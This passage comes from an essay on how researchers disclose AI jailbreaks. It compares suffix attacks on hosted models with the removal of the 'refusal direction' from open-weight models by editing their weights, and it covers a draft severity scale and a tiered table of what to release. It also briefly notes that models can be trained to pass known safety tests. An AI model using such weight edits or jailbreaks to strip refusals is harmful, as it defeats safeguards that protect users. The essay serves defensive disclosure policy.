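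The process fails at the third step for weights that people have already downloaded. If Arditi and colleagues had told Meta about the refusal direction in Llama 3 and waited 45 days, Meta still could not have changed the existing copies. Private reports are more useful just before a release. For example, during the two weeks when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, a warning could still have changed the model it released.

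### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Companies that receive many reports need to decide which to fix first. Software security has standard severity scores for this, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, developed with outside partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four things:

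- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak gives attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon or if attackers could combine it with another.

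A jailbreak's severity score can fall without any change to the model. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw found in 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score on Anthropic's scale, even if the model doesn't change. A technique scores zero for discoverability if specialists need months to find it or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it scores the maximum if it is public. The scale doesn't account for what defenders learn from publication, so it can help a company decide how fast to act, but it isn't enough for a researcher to decide whether to publish.

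The draft covers only cyberattacks, and it defines jailbreaks as ways of prompting a model, which leaves out edits to the weights. A company that rates jailbreaks in its own product has some reason to rate them low, although shared criteria would let outsiders challenge the rating.

### What to release and to whom

"Publishing" can mean several things, and each adds a different group of potential attackers. The table uses refusal removal as the example.

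| What researchers release | Attackers who gain most | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that one direction controls refusal | Experts who can work out a method | A warning and a starting point for defences |
| The method | People who can program and run models | A way to test their own models |
| The code | People who can run someone else's program | Faster tests that are easier to compare |
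| The computed directions | People who have the weights and want to skip a step | An exact check of the original results |
| The edited model | Anyone who can download and run it | Very little that they could not make themselves |

Shevlane and Dafoe describe the people who gain most from publication as in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose 1,000 people want a model without refusals. Ten could discover the method on their own, 100 could follow a paper, 400 could run published code, and 950 could use a finished model. Publishing the paper would then help 90 more people, releasing the code would help another 300, and releasing the model would help another 550.

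These gaps close over time, because each release makes the next easier to produce. The weight edit is one short equation, so a competent programmer could write the code from the paper, and anyone who has the weights can compute the directions with little computing power. Withholding the code would therefore have slowed people down only briefly, and it would have made the result harder to check. Withholding edited models, by contrast, hardly hinders defenders and shuts out the largest group of potential attackers, at least until somebody else uploads a model.

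Delaying publication is useful only if someone uses the time. A developer can use it to update its filters against a suffix attack. When refusal removal was published in 2024, no defence was ready to install, so a delay would mainly have postponed the work on one. Others may also replicate the work in the meantime. While OpenAI was withholding GPT-2, two master's students replicated it and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

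Researchers can also share a finding only with people they have vetted. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that AI models answer questions on subjects such as advanced virology only for users with verified credentials, such as a post at a recognised institution. Researchers could use the same check to decide who receives a sensitive paper. But a rule based on institutions would have excluded Arditi, the lead author of the refusal paper, who gave his affiliation as "Independent". A better test might be whether someone maintains a model or a defence that the finding affects.

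Defensive findings also need some care in disclosure. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended keeping some safety tests in reserve, because developers who know every test may train their models to pass them without making the models safer. Researchers who publish work on a monitor can likewise describe its design and error rates but withhold the deployed version, which outside experts could examine under a confidentiality agreement.

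### Four questions about two attacks

The arguments above come down to four practical questions, which have different answers for suffix attacks and refusal removal.

| Question | A suffix attack on a hosted model | Refusal removal in open weights |
|---|---|---|
| What does it add to known methods? | Automation, since handwritten jailbreaks already worked | Convenience, since fine-tuning already worked |
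| Who can fix it? | The company, for all users at once, though perhaps only in part | Nobody, for copies that people have already downloaded |
| How soon would others find it? | Probably within months | Probably soon, since other teams were already steering refusals in 2023 |
| What do defenders lose if it is withheld? | A way to test models and retrain filters | A warning before they release weights, and the basis for several defences |

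Coordinated disclosure is a reasonable choice for the suffix attack. The researcher tells every affected company, waits for a fixed period, then publishes the method without working suffixes. The wait should be fairly short, because other people may find the same attack and a company can't promise a complete fix no matter how long it has.

Delaying disclosure of refusal removal achieves little unless a developer is about to release a model. Developers need to know that refusals will not survive the release of the weights, since that affects what to remove from the training data and whether to release the model at all. This favours publishing the finding and the method, but the case for publishing polished tools and edited models is much weaker.

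The risk of disclosure also changes with time. Arditi and colleagues judged the danger of their method partly by the models of 2024, which they considered fairly low-risk. But the method still worked in 2026 on GLM-5.3, a far more capable model. Once a researcher publishes a general technique, others can use it on later models, so the risk depends on how much harm those models could do without refusals.

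A harder case would arise if a defence really did make open weights resistant to editing, a developer released a dangerous model because of that protection, and a researcher then found a way to break it. The attack would make possible edits that known methods could not, and nobody could repair the copies already released. Publishing it would warn other developers not to rely on the same defence, but would also leave the released model permanently open to editing. A private warning to developers who use or plan to use the defence looks better than immediate publication, even though it would probably leak eventually. Researchers can avoid this problem by breaking a defence before anyone relies on it, which is a good reason to publish proposed defences early and invite attacks on them.

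### When defenders do not need the method

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement does not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

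Secrecy harms defenders less here than it would with refusal removal, because a remedy already exists. The US government's newer "post-quantum" standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the flaws. Organisations can switch to them without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule.

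They do not seem to expect the secret to last. They point out that laboratories outside America are doing such research too. Two companies have separately made similar discoveries, which suggests that a third could as well. Secrecy gives other organisations time to make the switch, so its value depends on how quickly they do it.

The partial announcement also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had rattled markets. People who know that a flaw exists but not which systems it affects have to guess, and some will overestimate how many. Outside cryptographers can't check the claims or look for related flaws.

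Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described in detail one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details did not help attackers break anything, and it gave cryptographers a reason to improve or avoid HAWK before anyone depended on it.

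Refusal removal has no equivalent of the post-quantum standards, so developers would have had no safer design to switch to if Arditi and colleagues had announced that they could cheaply remove refusals from open models but withheld the method. Developers would also have needed the method to test any defence they built.
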